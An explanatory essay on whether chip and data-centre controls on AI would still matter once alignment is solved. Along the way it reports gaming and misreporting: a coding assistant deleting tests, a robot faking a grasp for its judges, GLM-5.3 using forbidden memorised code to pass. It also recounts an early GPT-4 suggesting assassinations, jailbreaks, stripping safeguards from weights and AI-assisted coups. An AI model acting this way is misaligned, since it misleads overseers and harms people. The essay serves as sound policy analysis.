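# Whether controls on AI hardware and infrastructure would still matter if alignment were solved

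## What is claimed, and what would it mean to solve alignment?

Controls on AI hardware and infrastructure are rules about AI that a government or company checks or enforces through the physical things AI runs on: specialised chips, the data centres that hold thousands of them, and the networks between them. Some already exist, such as export controls, which limit which AI chips a manufacturer may sell to which countries. Others are still proposals, such as chips that stop working without a current licence.

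Much of the interest in controls on AI hardware and infrastructure comes from the worry that AI systems might one day act against the people who built them. AI alignment is the field of research that tries to prevent this. Some researchers argue that the controls would still matter if the field succeeded, because people could still do harm with an obedient system, a well-meaning system could still make a terrible mistake, and chips and data centres would remain a good place to limit both. Critics reply that by then the controls would be unnecessary, would not work, or would give too much power to whoever ran them. The disagreement depends largely on what people mean by "solved", and they use the word for quite different outcomes.

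### Alignment, misuse, malfunction, misalignment

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what a specified person or group, its principal, wants. Suppose a traveller asks a phone assistant for the cheapest direct train. An assistant that looks for that train is aligned with the traveller, but one that looks for the ticket that earns its maker a commission may be aligned with the maker. The word therefore means little unless we specify the principal, and even then it can refer to different targets. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, repeats the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of possible targets: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Following a smoker's instruction to order cigarettes, for example, may not serve the smoker's interests.

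Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write letters in the style of a bank. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the word more narrowly, for harm that a user causes against the developer's intent. This leaves out cases where a developer or government deliberately uses its own system to harm people, which the wider definition includes.

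Malfunction is unintended harm caused by error, faulty setup or interaction, without the system pursuing a wrong goal. For example, a calendar assistant reads 4/5 as the fourth of May when the clinic meant the fifth of April, and a patient misses an appointment. The nearest category in the DeepMind paper is "mistakes", such as when an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "malfunctions" more broadly to include loss of control over AI. Here, loss of control counts as misalignment when it happens because the system is pursuing its own ends.

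A system is misaligned when it pursues goals, or knowingly takes actions, that its principal does not want. For example, a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests even though it has every indication that the programmer wants a program that works.

The calendar and the coding assistant differ in what each system was trying to do and what it knew, which is easy to forget once the damage is done. Großmann warns that if people treat any harmful outcome as evidence of misalignment, the term becomes a catch-all explanation for failure. He proposes judging a system against a target fixed in advance. His warning matters here because anyone who counts every AI accident as misalignment makes "solving alignment would end AI accidents" true by definition. The boundary between misalignment and malfunction is still not sharp. Shah and colleagues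 adopt what they call a very expansive notion of knowing, which includes an "instinctive" bias that training has left in a model, so they count as misalignment some failures that a layman would call malfunctions.

### Three senses of "solved"

The most modest claim is that alignment is *solved in principle*. This means that somebody knows a method for building a capable AI system that reliably tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not anyone else uses the method.

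A stronger claim is that the leading developers use such a method and that their systems do follow their principals, who might be the company, its customers or a government. If so, alignment is *solved at the frontier*. Less advanced developers might still have misaligned systems, and the principals might still have bad aims.

The strongest claim is that alignment is *solved everywhere*, meaning that every capable system in use, whoever built it, has broadly good aims. This claim covers more systems than the weaker ones do. It also sets a different standard for their aims, since a system that faithfully serves a criminal is aligned with its principal but does not have broadly good aims.

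People have recognized the gap between the modest claim and the others for some time. *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* (2022), an essay about engineering jobs in AI policy, describes a scenario in which researchers discover good safety methods but developers do not adopt them widely enough to prevent bad outcomes.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, offers a definition exact enough to set beside these three. His subject is superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outstrips any human expert at nearly every mental task. On his account, solving the problem takes four things:

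- Safety: no loss of control has occurred. In a loss of control, AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, and end up as the dominant actors on the planet.
- Benefits: some people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI.
- Creation: someone has built superintelligent AI agents.
- Elicitation: someone can safely get those agents to use their main beneficial abilities.

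Carlsmith points out that this definition does not rule out misuse. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI tries to do so, it has not "gone rogue", because its designers intended that. The Benefits condition requires only that somebody could use superintelligence well, so a totalitarian regime that could cure diseases with it but mostly uses it for bad ends also meets the condition. The definition also does not require any particular motive, so an agent that behaves well only because its developers have left it no better option would satisfy it, although that agent is not aligned with them in the sense used here.

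Carlsmith also lists stricter standards that he does not require, including safety for the first few decades and permanent safety. He calls solving alignment "very much not enough" to rule out a later loss of control, because one developer might solve it while a less careful rival is about to lose control of its own systems. His earlier *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)* was stricter on this point, requiring safe methods to be competitive enough that no other actor caused an AI takeover by building less safe systems. His later standard falls between solved in principle and solved at the frontier, since it requires at least one developer, but not all of them, to have succeeded with real systems.

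Großmann doubts that anyone will be entitled to call alignment solved. He bases part of his case on proofs that, for simple feed-forward networks, checking a non-trivial alignment property over every possible input is NP-hard, which means that no known procedure does it quickly in all cases. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the question is undecidable, which means that no procedure can settle it in every case. He grants that these are worst-case results and that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. The proofs also limit only what anyone can certify, and a system could have the right aims without a certificate. Carlsmith makes the same point in his notes, where he holds that success does not strictly require verification. That seems right as a philosopher's definition, but a government deciding whether to lift controls has to act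 on what it can find out, so Großmann's doubt matters for that decision under any of the three senses.

### Technical governance, and why compute gets the attention

Technical governance here means rules about AI that someone checks or enforces through hardware and infrastructure. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) uses "technical AI governance" more broadly, for all technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. It maps the field as a grid of six capacities (assessment, access, verification, security, turning goals into requirements, and monitoring the wider ecosystem) and four targets (data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment). The field includes checking where a chip is, which fits the narrower meaning, as well as testing models for dangerous abilities and tracing AI-generated text, which do not. The paper also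 draws a useful distinction between governance work and alignment work. Alignment research tries to make AI systems safer directly, whereas governance tools help people make decisions about AI and ensure they are carried out, so success at one does not automatically bring success at the other.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute and singles out four of compute's properties.

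Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. The paper cites one estimate that there were only about 140 data centres in the roughly 100-megawatt class in 2023. Compute is also excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone who has downloaded a research paper can share it freely. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and measure their speed and memory. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. When the paper appeared, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML produced, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors.

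Sastry and colleagues rate the other ingredients of AI, and the finished model, on the same four properties. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
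| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

People do harm with trained models, which are hard to find and count. Controlling compute is attractive largely as a stand-in for controlling the models.

The paper describes three uses for this leverage. Visibility means knowing who is developing and using powerful AI, for instance because cloud companies must report very large training runs. Allocation means influencing who gets computing power and for what, as when a government steers it towards defensive research. Enforcement means getting people to follow the rules, by cutting off an offender's access or by building limits into the chips. None of these refers to misalignment. A regulator could want to know who is running ten thousand chips, and to be able to stop them, even if every system on those chips did exactly what its owner asked.

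### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the argument for keeping the controls goes like this.

1. After alignment is solved, people can still cause serious harm with AI systems, and AI systems can still cause it by accident.
2. Some of that harm depends on hardware or infrastructure that others can observe or withhold.
3. Controls on that hardware or infrastructure can reduce the harm.
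4. The reduction is worth what it costs, and no cheaper measure would achieve it.

If all four hold, at least some controls would be worth having after alignment is solved, but not necessarily all of them. For example, a reporting duty for the largest data centres might be worth having even if a lock on every chip is not.

All four premises must also hold for the same harm. Chatbot fraud makes premise 1 plainly true, and enormous training runs make premise 2 plainly true, but a fraudster does not need an enormous training run. Sastry and colleagues write that a single copy of a model can run on relatively little compute, which makes it extremely hard to detect where people are running it. This is one of their reasons for regulating development as well as use. Once alignment is solved, though, much of the remaining danger lies in use. Premise 2 is therefore strongest for harms that require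 a great many copies running at once, or a new and more capable model. Even for these harms, it may weaken over time. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes in a primer on AI chips that the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability falls every year, so regulating chips can only provide more time.

Few writers defend the whole chain. Premise 1 has the most advocates. Matuschak (2023), in *Aligned AI still poses terrible risk*, argues briefly that an AI perfectly aligned with a terrorist's values can still create a horrific bioweapon. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue at length that aligned AI of general, human-like ability would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse. They call good governance "essential", which is a weaker claim than a call for controls on chips. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) comes closer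 to a control, proposing that unsafe systems should have no legal way into critical infrastructure. It supports this by claiming that aligned actors inside broken institutions caused history's worst financial, medical and industrial disasters, but this is an analogy with humans and does not show how often AI systems would fail in the same way.

Premises 2 and 3 come mostly from the literature on compute, which seldom covers what would happen after alignment is solved. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), a design for chips with a built-in off-switch, lists both misuse and loss of control among its reasons and does not separate the two. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an essay that forecasts when chips with built-in checks could arrive, never discusses alignment. It concludes that hardware checks might stop companies from training models in secret, terrorists from acquiring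 bioweapons with AI's help, and hostile states from putting AI to military use. People do all three on purpose, so the reasoning would also apply to a world of obedient systems, though the essay does not make that argument.

### How the premises fare under each sense

If alignment is solved only in principle, there is little dispute about premise 1. Misuse and malfunction remain, and so does misalignment, since developers don't have to use the method. The case for controls is then much the same as it is today. If alignment is solved at the frontier, misalignment is mainly a problem with less careful developers' systems, and the leading systems will do what their principals ask, even if the request is terrible. Premise 1 still holds, and the argument depends on premises 2 to 4.

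If alignment is solved everywhere, most of premise 1 no longer holds. Misalignment is ruled out by assumption, and so is most misuse, because a system with broadly good aims would refuse to help a terrorist. Some misuse would remain because users could deceive the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still get harmful outputs from current systems by breaking a request into smaller steps, and good aims alone would not reveal a user's real intentions. What remains of premise 1 is mainly malfunction, including harm that arises when many systems interact, even if none is individually at fault. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm, meaning harm on the scale of humanity, to be significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. They make no such claim about harm from interactions between systems, which falls under what they call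 structural risks, a category they consider much bigger and much harder for an AI developer to address.

Premise 2 then loses most of its support in the case of chips, because the agent that overloads a transmission line needs a connection to the grid but not much computing power. Limits on what an AI system may connect to could still help, so premises 2 and 3 are better supported for infrastructure than for chips. For mistakes, premise 4 looks weakest. Shah and colleagues list remedies that involve no control over hardware: more capable systems, staged deployment, automatic checks on an AI's actions, and keeping AI out of situations where the stakes are extreme. Systems with good aims would presumably cooperate with all of them. Premise 4 is more open for harm from interaction, since the same paper has no ready list of remedies for structural risks, which Shah and colleagues expect will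 often need new norms or institutions.

Even if alignment were "solved everywhere" at some moment, it might not stay that way, because anyone with enough chips could train a new system with worse aims the following year. If chip controls were what prevented this, lifting them because alignment was solved would put the solution at risk. That would be a reason to keep them even under the sense of "solved" least favourable to the case for controls, provided that no less burdensome measure could do the same job.

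## How could people misuse an AI that is aligned?

An aligned system tries to do what its principal wants, and this definition doesn't limit what the principal may want. In 2023 Friederich built an argument on this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), future AI that would do virtually all intellectual work much better than people can. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarize the argument, a completely aligned AGI does whatever its operators ask, and because it outperforms everyone else, it may give them more power than any present technology could. They add that plausibly nobody can be trusted with that much power, and that if several groups had it, any one of them could try to subjugate the rest.

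Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that misuse on this scale needs alignment, because a would-be dictator cannot carry out a plan with many steps if the system keeps pursuing something else. The risk is therefore that misaligned AGI takes power for itself or that aligned AGI helps a person take it. They first present this as a dilemma, but they think the argument from the definition alone fails, so they soften it to a tradeoff whose size depends on the alignment technique and the circumstances.

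### Aligned with whom?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung refer to an alignment target, A, instead of "operators". A is the group whose goals the system's goals match, which might be the designers, the users, all humans or some other group. Members of A can use the system for their own benefit. The system gives no weight to the wishes of anyone outside A, so there is no limit to how badly those people may fare.

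Suppose the forty members of a fishing cooperative in a small harbour have an AI system that is fully aligned with them. They want higher incomes, and the system finds that the easiest way to raise them is to object to every licence renewal in the next harbour along the coast until the boat owners there give up. The system is working properly and is still aligned with the members, but it harms people outside the cooperative. A licensing officer would probably stop this, or the rival boat owners would buy a similar system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have in mind a system so much more capable than everyone outside the group it is aligned with that no such check would work.

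If A expands to include the rival harbour, the customers and eventually every moral patient (any being whose interests count morally), alignment with A no longer implies that the system ignores somebody's claims. This blocks the purely conceptual argument, because one cannot infer a risk of misuse from the meaning of "aligned" alone.

Aligning an AI with everyone does not make misuse unlikely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that the same techniques can realign the system with one person or group, so in practice even the people it was aligned with are at risk from whoever can apply those techniques. People's interests can also conflict, as when two harbours want the same fish. A system aligned with both needs a rule for settling the conflict, and whoever writes that rule has considerable influence over who loses.

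The potential for misuse also depends on whether an AI's goals keep matching its users' goals over time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call a system *statically* aligned with A if its goals agree with A's current goals, whatever A comes to want later, and *dynamically* aligned if its goals continue to agree with A's as A's goals change. Suppose the cooperative wants to share the fishing grounds fairly in spring, but in autumn a new chairman persuades the members to drive the other harbour out. A dynamically aligned system would go along with them, while a statically aligned one would keep to the spring plan, which protects the rivals. But if the members had instead decided in autumn to stop fishing because stocks were collapsing, the statically aligned system would have carried on against their wishes and would by then be misaligned. Dynamic alignment therefore allows longer and more elaborate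 misuse, whereas static alignment can become misalignment over time. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether today's training methods produce static or dynamic alignment.

Alignment also comes in degrees, and more of it is not always safer. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" between low and high alignment. A developer will not release a very badly aligned system, since a disaster would hurt the developer too. But the developer may profit from releasing a somewhat better aligned system even though the remaining risk of accidents and misuse, which falls mostly on other people, is still too high for society. Anyone who claims that alignment is solved at the frontier should therefore explain how reliable the systems are and who bears the remaining risk.

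### Misuse by users

A user who misuses a system is often not its principal. Guest and colleagues define alignment by what the developer intended, because companies that offer chatbots to the public usually limit what the chatbots will do for customers. If a customer asks for help with a weapon and the developer has forbidden such help, a system better aligned with the developer is more likely to refuse, so in this case alignment reduces misuse.

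The result is different if the system is aligned with the user. Guest and colleagues recount how OpenAI trained GPT-4 in two rounds, first to be as helpful as possible and then to be harmless. An outside tester who tried it between rounds reported that it did its best to satisfy any request, however vile. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and gave names and reasons. This is one tester's account, and OpenAI never meant to release that version, but it shows that a model can become more aligned with its user and more dangerous in the same round of training.

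Suppose alignment is solved for frontier models, and they are aligned to developers who forbid serious harm. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's training, should become rare. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that no laboratory has yet stopped them, and would count a model as aligned in this respect only once jailbreaks no longer worked on it. A user could still lie to the model about who they are or why they are asking.

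For biological weapons, the best evidence of how much harm a user could do with a helpful AI system comes from a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use ordinary internet resources and 77 to use the same resources plus the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so the trial comes closer than a test of the public products would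 to showing how much a model that complies with dangerous requests can help a novice.

The models made little difference to the main result. Four participants with access to them (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) without. More participants with the models succeeded at the core task of growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), but the difference was just short of statistical significance. So few people finished all three tasks that the trial could not detect modest effects on the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they added after seeing the data. They estimated that participants with the language models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (more than a doubling).

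Participants with the models were no more likely to finish, but a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. The models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often got specific technical details wrong. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Lack of practical skill and the models' own mistakes held these novices back. Better alignment would not have fixed either problem, but more capable models might, so the result is a poor guide to models released since. It is also weak evidence about people who already have laboratory training. It does count against the claim that an obedient chatbot of mid-2025 could turn almost anyone into a bioterrorist, and anyone who bases premise 1 on that example needs newer evidence.

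### Misuse by developers

If the person who wants to do harm is the principal, alignment offers no protection. Guest and colleagues call this the *bad principal problem*. They think alignment makes it worse, because an aligned system is more useful to a malicious principal and less likely to cause an accident that also harms the principal, who then has one less reason to hold back. They also accept that misuse could reasonably include the acts of a principal who means well but is mistaken about what is right, which would make the problem much larger.

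The most obvious people to misuse an aligned AI are its developers, since they can choose what it is trained to want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this the most straightforward scenario. Developers do not currently build systems that obey them in everything, and GPT-4 would refuse some requests no matter who made them. But developers who trained a model to refuse can retrain it to comply, or use the same methods to align a second model with worse goals. Someone who steals the weights could do much the same, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not treat thieves as a separate case.

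Alignment methods can be used for harmful purposes as well as good ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the researchers who developed constitutional AI, a technique in which a model learns from feedback that another model gives according to written principles. Those researchers acknowledged that their method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems", because it makes it easier to train systems that behave as their creators intend.

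### Misuse by those who command the developers

A developer may also act on somebody else's orders. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) collects cases in which a government or an owner has decided what a model should say. Chinese rules from August 2023 require the output of generative AI to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or government authority. The regulator reportedly expects companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The companies meet these requirements with the same methods that other developers use to stop a model from explaining how to build a bomb.

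Ball and Hackemann also discuss Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, and they report that the model's tone shifted soon afterwards. They recognise that people disagree about when such intervention becomes misuse, and propose a strict test. It must violate internationally recognised human rights, or serve the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or contest the decision. Refusing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, as some Chinese chatbots do, plainly meets the first criterion for misuse. It is more debatable whether adjusting a chatbot's political opinions meets the second, particularly if the owner announces the change and users can switch to a rival.

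Although neither case is a catastrophe, they are the clearest evidence that alignment with a principal can harm people outside A, because both have already happened and the systems were doing roughly what the people in charge wanted. It would be odd to call them failures to solve alignment, unless "solved" means solved everywhere.

Using AI to seize a state, or to keep control of one indefinitely, would be far worse. Anyone who attempts this today needs the help of many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to process paperwork, and engineers have to keep the phones working or cut them off. Any of them may refuse, stall or warn somebody, which protects people even in countries where the law is weak. If AI systems could do most of that work and were aligned with one leader, the leader would need far fewer willing people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that a small group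 like this might take control covertly or manipulate the population into accepting its rule. The group would not need to own the AI company, since a government could coerce the developers into retraining a system that had started out with decent goals.

The argument about coups assumes that alignment has been solved for at least the most advanced systems, because a plotter with an unreliable system would have to worry that it might botch the coup or pursue its own goals. The argument also assumes that AI can replace soldiers and officials across a whole state, and that other governments, companies and citizens have AI too weak by comparison to help them resist. Nobody has yet observed either condition, so the argument rests on reasoning rather than a track record and deserves less confidence than the argument about censorship.

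Using AI to seize power is the kind of misuse most relevant to the argument for hardware controls, because doing the work of an army or a civil service would take a very large number of AI copies running at once, and so a great deal of computing power. But the people best placed to seize power this way may also run the controls.

### Would a system with good values refuse?

All of this assumes that the system goes along with the plan. One could object that a properly aligned system would have good values of its own, recognize the plot, and refuse to help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept much of this. They expect that an AGI that coherently pursued a fixed set of goals over long periods, including resisting misuse, would usually manage to resist it, because it would be cleverer than the people trying to misuse it. If alignment is solved everywhere, such resistance would prevent most deliberate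 misuse. But people might not build such systems, and the systems might not stay that way.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect commercial pressure to lead companies to align AI with paying users, even where this weakens protection against misuse. They ask who would want an assistant that deliberately resists doing what one asks. They also acknowledge that bad publicity, liability and the threat of regulation give companies reasons to prevent misuse. The history of GPT-4 fits both views. OpenAI first trained the model to be helpful, but then took on a second round of training to make it refuse some customers' requests. The market seems to tolerate refusals of requests that hardly any customer makes. It is less clear that it would tolerate refusals that inconvenienced a large, lawful customer, such as a defence ministry.

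Corrigibility seems a more serious problem, because safety researchers themselves want it. A system is *corrigible* if people can correct it from outside, including by changing its goals. Researchers want this because their first attempt at good values may well be wrong in a way they notice only later. But overseers who can replace bad goals with good ones can also replace good goals with bad ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that anyone who gets a corrigible system realigned to themselves can use it for any purpose.

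A developer might build a system that declines harmful work but never resists being switched off or retrained. This would help against users, who cannot retrain it, and against an official who needs an improper order carried out that afternoon. It would not stop a developer, or somebody commanding the developer, who had a few weeks to retrain the system first. Stopping them would require either a system that resists its own developers, which few people would trust, or a check that does not depend on the system. This is probably the best reason to think that an AI's good values cannot replace external controls, and it applies even if every AI system is aligned at some particular moment.

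Someone could also misuse an aligned AI by splitting a harmful request into smaller steps, because the AI may lack the information it needs to recognize the harm. A swindler might have one assistant write a touching letter from a grandson short of money, another compile a list of pensioners from a parish newsletter, and a third turn the list into address labels. Each request is reasonable on its own. An assistant that saw all three might become suspicious, but the swindler can spread them across three accounts or three companies.

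An assistant that refused anything that could conceivably form part of a crime would be useless to honest people. The more promising remedies lie outside the model, and include checking who the customers are and keeping records that allow someone to connect one request with another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list identity checks on customers among the measures that plausibly reduce the risks from both misuse and misalignment. These checks apply to accounts and cloud services and do not require any change to a chip.

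Splitting the task does not help with every crime. The swindler's scheme is easy to split because each part is simple and he can put the parts together himself. In the biology trial, the 77 participants who had language models could ask them about every step without a filter, yet only four completed the core tasks. Getting around a refusal helps a novice less than one might expect when the hard part is practical skill.

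### The comparison with nuclear technology

Ball and Hackemann liken alignment methods to nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and the atomic bomb. The comparison can also be applied to a world in which alignment is solved at the frontier, because nuclear technology very reliably does what its users want. Reactors produce electricity when their operators want it, and warheads are built to explode only when somebody with the authority gives the order. Almost everyone still thinks the world needs inspectors, guards and treaties, because the remaining danger comes from what governments and terrorists might choose to do.

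The comparison successfully answers the claim that reliable technology needs no outside control. It shows that a reliable technology can still be misused, which is all that premise 1 requires. It gives much less evidence about whether the same sort of control would work for AI.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that favour those who doubt the need for controls. An AI system with good values might refuse an order, which a warhead cannot do. AI is also useful to almost everybody every day, so restricting it as tightly as plutonium would deprive people of far more than the restrictions on plutonium do.

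For enforcement, the most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that a trained model can be copied. A country that has one bomb needs more fissile material to make a second, and that material is scarce and hard to produce in secret. A trained model is a file, so anyone who obtains the weights can duplicate them at almost no cost. The original stays where it was, so the copying may go unnoticed, and no inspector can recover every copy. A copy also doesn't have to keep the values its developer gave it. Guest and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers were enough to remove most of the safety features from a language model whose weights were available. If that remains true of more capable models, someone could cheaply modify a model that refuses to help terrorists so that it helps them.

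Large collections of AI chips are a better match for fissile material, since they are expensive, bulky and made by few suppliers. The comparison therefore works fairly well for building a powerful new model or running a vast number of copies, but poorly for a single stolen or published copy. Guest and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about how to keep capable, obedient AI from bad principals. They recommend that governments control access to very large computing clusters, but they expect that keeping malicious actors from obtaining the weights of other developers' powerful models will matter more.

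## Would one working method make every AI system safe?

In *The second system problem*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight tells a story in which a working safety method makes only one AI safe. A careful builder solves the very hard problem of making an AI that would never hurt anyone or build another AI that could. A second builder admires the result, builds another AI sloppily, and ends up with one that kills everyone.

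In the story, AI is dangerous unless its builder takes care, and one dangerous system is enough for a catastrophe. If so, even once people know how to build a safe AI, they must still permanently prevent anyone, anywhere, from building an unsafe one. According to dynomight, the obvious ways to try are regulation, secrecy about research, limits on access to AI hardware, and worldwide surveillance. Progress on alignment provides none of these, and they may be harder to achieve than alignment.

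One could instead try to limit the damage any single system can do. dynomight borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from some glass, some metal and a battery. People in that world might abandon their cities. If the population of the continental United States were spread evenly, the zone of heavy damage from the country's most powerful warhead would contain only about 1,200 people. But unlike a bomb, an AI much cleverer than its opponents might look for a way around such a precaution.

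The second system problem is most serious if alignment is solved only in principle, but it could return even after alignment is solved everywhere. It supports premise 1, that serious harm remains possible. It gives much weaker support to premise 3, since dynomight says only that limits on hardware and the other measures might work.

### Why someone might not use the method

The method might make a system worse at its job. As dynomight notes, whatever makes an AI safe could also make it slower, less intelligent, less well informed or less free to act. Safe systems are a subset of all possible systems, so the most effective safe one can at most equal the most effective overall. But no developer gets to choose from all possible systems. A company with a budget and a deadline chooses among the few it knows how to build, and a method that makes those more reliable could leave it with a better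 product. Logic alone therefore can't settle whether safety makes a system less effective, because that depends on the method.

Developers might not use a working method even if its only drawback were delay. If it adds four months of testing and a rival is three months behind, a developer that uses it will come second unless the rival uses it too. Guest and colleagues argue that such competition can make it rational for each developer to spend too little on reducing large-scale risks. Developers also capture much of the value of their systems without bearing an equivalent share of the harm from a catastrophe, although Guest and colleagues say they have not tried to measure the imbalance.

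Developers can misapply the method through carelessness, even without a bad incentive. A developer soon finds out whether a model has become more useful, because customers react and test scores rise. It is much harder to see whether the model has become less likely to cause a rare disaster, so a team can skip a step and notice nothing. With many developers, at least one lapse can become likely even if each developer is usually careful. If twenty developers each had a 95 per cent chance of applying the method correctly, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that all twenty got it right would be only 36 per cent. These numbers are invented, and most lapses would presumably not be catastrophic.

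Other developers also might not know the method. Its inventor could keep it secret for commercial advantage, or out of caution, since a discovery that makes AI safer may also help people build more powerful AI. For such discoveries, Guest and colleagues suggest considering whether to share them only with people who work on safeguards. They admit that restricting access conflicts with scientific openness, makes errors harder to find, and will often be the wrong choice.

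Making an alignment method cheaper or better known would not prevent deliberate misuse of AI. A terrorist or a dictator also wants a system that reliably does as it is told, and would gladly use the method.

### How quickly others catch up

A carelessly built second system matters more if it is nearly as capable as the first. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so these models give a public measure of how soon the leaders' abilities become available to everyone else.

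Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, scores models' overall ability on its Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it reported that since January the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

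An overall score is a poor guide to any particular danger. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published better evidence on computer attacks in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The strongest open-weight model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The institute also tested it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

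AISI therefore estimates the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such exercises and the simulated networks have no active defenders. It also warns that the finding does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in ability two closed models made in April 2026. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the successor model GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber skills.

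The estimated gap depends heavily on the choice of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, looked about two months behind on its developer's published results, five months behind on AISI's short tasks, and about eight months behind in tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that were not public, so its figure is less likely to be skewed by a developer's choice of flattering tests or by questions that appeared in the model's training data.

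Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used yet another index to measure how long before each open-weight release a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score. Several flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight leader in December 2026, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case the true lag is longer.

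The measures differ on whether the gap is closing, but they all show a gap of months. If the pattern held, a developer that solved alignment for its best model in January and kept the method to itself could expect another developer to have a model of similar general ability by about September. That model might or might not be aligned, since the figures measure only ability.

Someone who wanted a second system would not have to train one, because people who hold a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Some models have few safeguards to begin with. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on tests in which the company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to carry out thirteen simulated attacks. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once.

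### The false sense of security

A working method could also increase the danger if it made people less careful. Guest and colleagues call this the false sense of security problem and describe several ways it could arise.

People may think a particular system is better aligned than it is. In one early experiment, researchers trained a robot to grasp an object, and human judges watched through a camera to decide whether it had succeeded. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to grasp the object without doing so.

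In a more recent example, reported by Help Net Security, Irregular tested GLM-5.3 and explicitly forbade it to reproduce computer code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the remembered code to reach correct answers. An examiner who checked only the answers would have given it high scores. Irregular warned that such scores could mislead people deciding whether to deploy a model, and that training on them could teach the model to break more instructions. The case is evidence of how easily a test can mislead, but not of which developers are more careful, because Irregular did not show that closed models obey such instructions better.

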